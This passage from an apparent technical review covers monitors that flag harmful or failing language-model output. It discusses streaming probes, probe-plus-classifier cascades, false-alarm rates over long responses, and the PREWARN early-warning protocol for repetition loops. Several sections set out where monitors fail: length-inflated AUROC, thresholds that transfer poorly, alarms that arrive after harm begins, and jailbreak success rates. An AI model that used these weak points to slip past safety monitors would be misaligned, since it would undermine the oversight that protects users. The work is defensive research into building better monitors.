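### False alarms and the length of a response

A streaming monitor can stop a response at any token, so false alarms add up over tokens as they did over turns in *AgentDecept*. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 token in 10,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless response of T tokens is

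1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵀ.

This is about 1% for 100 tokens and 33% for 4,000.

In practice, a monitor's errors are correlated, because neighbouring tokens share a subject and because many monitors smooth their scores. If false flags come in runs of 20 tokens, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens produces one run per 200,000 tokens, and only about 2% of 4,000-token responses contain one. Errors can also concentrate in certain responses. Suppose 1% of harmless responses discuss a sensitive subject, and the monitor flags 1% of the tokens in those responses and none in the others. The overall error rate is still 1 in 10,000, but at most 1% of harmless responses can raise a false alarm, however long they are.

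If scores drift upwards as a response gets longer, false flags become more common late in the text, and a false-flag rate measured on short responses underestimates the rate on long ones.

An operator therefore can't predict from the rate per token how many responses the monitor will interrupt. A better method is to collect harmless responses of the same lengths as those in actual use, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of responses exceeds it. The highest score already includes the effects of length, correlation and drift.

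In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) calculated how length affects the chance that random alarms interrupt a response, using real responses from three models. They set the alarm rate at about 1 token in 10,000, which would interrupt about 5% of normal responses. The same rate would interrupt 29% to 35% of the failed responses, all of which ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens.

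Even random scores would seem to detect these failures, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. If every token gets an independent random score, the highest score in a response of T₁ tokens exceeds the highest in one of T₂ tokens with probability T₁/(T₁ + T₂). For 4,096 and 500 tokens, this probability is 0.89. A test of a monitor that uses the highest token score therefore needs harmful and harmless responses of similar length.

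### Streaming monitors for harmful content

In use, the Anthropic probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average,

e(t) = γz(t) + (1 − γ)e(t − 1),

which requires storing only one number. If γ is 0.1 and the raw output jumps from −4 to 4, the moving average rises above zero after 7 tokens. An ordinary mean that already covers 1,000 tokens would take another 1,000.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better, but it flagged fewer harmless scientific requests than the probe.

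The final system combines the two. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the classifier reads the exchange too, and the system uses 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This threshold can be low because a false alarm only uses some extra computation. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Kramár and colleagues also found that a combination worked best. Their probe referred 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two together made fewer errors than either alone.

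In the test on the 7,000 exchanges, an alarm at any point in the response counted as a successful defence, so the result doesn't show how much harmful text the model had written before the alarm.

The softmax-weighted loss can still let a single alarming window dominate. *Segment-Level Coherence* proposes averaging the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and adding a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. On exchanges about biological weapons, these changes raised AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.974 to 0.982, but they increased the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by more than a third.

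Because the windows overlap, this design requires less independent evidence than it seems to. A token belongs to 16 windows, so one extreme token score can raise all of the eight highest window scores. The paper also reports that performance still deteriorates in long, harmless conversations between experts. Technical terms can keep scores high throughout these conversations, and smoothing can't remove persistently high scores.

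Li and colleagues built a monitor that reads the text itself, which makes it a useful comparison for probes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to score each token and stop the response after k flagged tokens. The versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reached F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, averaged over harmful and benign responses, and stopped harmful responses after 18% of the text on average. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained only on complete responses scored 0.93 on complete responses but 0.79 on partial ones. The monitor of the same size scored 0.97 on partial responses, so training on token labels made a large difference.

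Raising k to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from 0.99 to 0.91. In the example with independent errors, requiring two flags would cut the chance of a false alarm over 4,000 tokens from 33% to 6%. Requiring two flags would help much less if the flags came in runs.

Style may have contributed to the early stops, because before filtering, about 40% of the harmful responses in the dataset came from one uncensored model that wrote none of the benign ones. The 18% figure also doesn't show when the harm began, so an early stop could come before the first harmful sentence or well after it.

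### Detection and early warning

De Negri and colleagues propose PREWARN, a protocol that measures timing relative to the onset of a failure. They distinguish three tasks. Response classification means judging whether a finished response contains the failure, failure detection means judging whether the failure is under way at a given token, and early warning means predicting whether it will begin within the next 256 tokens.

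The operator first chooses an error budget β, such as the largest acceptable share of normal responses that raise an alarm. PREWARN then sets the threshold on validation data to the lowest τ for which

(normal responses that reach τ at any token) / (all normal responses) ≤ β,

and keeps it fixed for the test. Two measures describe early warning. Warning coverage is the share of tokens flagged among the 256 before the onset. The early-warning rate is the share of detected failures whose first alarm comes before the onset, and the protocol compares it with the rate for random alarms.

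The researchers applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. Three models wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test set ended in a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test data. The researchers then trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the loop began.

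On Apertus-8B, AUROC for whole responses stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. AUROC depends only on the highest score in each response, which usually occurs long after the loop has started. A rule that fires only when a response reaches the 4,096th token had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although it could never give a warning.

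| Model | First alarm before onset, probe | First alarm before onset, random alarms | Median first alarm, 5% budget | Median first alarm, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset | 38 tokens after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset | 250 tokens after |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset | 300 tokens after |

These figures are for probes on the unmodified models. The team also trained small additions to the layers below the probe, which require a second pass through those layers. At a 5% budget, the additions moved the median first alarm on Apertus to 232 tokens before the onset, but on Mistral the median first alarm still came after the onset. The additions more than doubled warning coverage on every model but barely changed the early-warning rate on Apertus and Llama, because many of the new flags fell in responses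 that already had an early alarm.

When false alarms were limited to 1%, the median alarm came after the onset on all three models, with or without these additions. Early warning therefore required accepting a fairly high rate of false alarms.

The thresholds also transferred imperfectly. On prompts from two sources left out of training, false alarms fell from about 5% of normal responses to less than 1%, and the plain probes' early-warning rate fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. A lower threshold would have kept false alarms within the budget and might have recovered some warnings.

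Some of the warnings may reflect response length. The probes flagged more tokens in normal responses as they grew longer, and most loops on Apertus and Llama began after a normal response would have ended. The probes still did better than six simpler methods based on length, repeated text or the model's confidence, none of which warned much more often than random alarms.

### Onsets of harmful content

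De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. Their lead times are specific to loops, but the problem with AUROC applies to any monitor that summarises a response by its highest score. Such a monitor can have a high AUROC even if it reacts only after most of the harmful text has appeared.

An answer may be harmful from its first sentence, which leaves almost no time for a warning within the response. The request can provide evidence earlier, whereas a loop may have no visible cause in the prompt. The onset of harm is also harder to define than the onset of a loop. It could be when the model agrees to help, when it gives the first dangerous detail, or when the details become usable. Using the last definition instead of the first could turn many late alarms into early warnings without any change in the monitor.

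PREWARN lets an operator limit missed failures instead of false alarms, which the operator may want for harmful content. A useful test would also report how many harmful tokens the model writes before the first alarm.

### Comparing the designs

Pooled and streaming probes usually apply one set of weights at every depth. If the direction rotates, those weights can't be optimal at every depth, and pooling can't fully correct for this. Pooling helps more with fading, because an average reduces noise and a maximum, like Chrabąszcz and colleagues' cumulative scores, keeps an early signal.

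Periodic reading at an inserted token, such as the assistant header, takes fairly little extra compute. If the header is five tokens long, a check every 100 tokens adds about 5% to the number of tokens the model processes. Reading at a fixed token doesn't prevent the scores from reversing, however. Lampinen and colleagues always read at the "Yes" or "No" of an answer, and the scores still reversed after some conversations.

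No published study appears to have compared all four designs on the same responses, so the last four columns of this table are inferred from separate experiments.

| Design | Extra cost | Delay | Fading | Rotation | Reversal | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | One reading per prompt | None, since it reads before the response | No exposure during the response, but it can't detect harm that the prompt doesn't determine | No exposure during the response | Possible after a long conversation | Low within a response, but new prompt formats can cause it |
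| Pooled over the finished response | One reading per token | Until the response ends | Low for a maximum if the signal was strong at some point, higher for a mean | Moderate, because one direction serves all depths | High if the context reverses the property | High for a maximum, which rises with length |
| Streaming | One reading per token | Several tokens or more after the signal appears | Moderate, because harm that starts late may give a weaker signal | Moderate, for the same reason as pooled probes | High if the context reverses the property | High, because one crossing can stop the response |
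| Periodic, at an inserted token | A few extra tokens per check | Up to one interval between checks | Low while harm continues, unknown after a long harmless stretch | Low up to 2,500 tokens in one study of harmful answers | Possible, even at a fixed token | Probably lower, with fewer and more similar readings |
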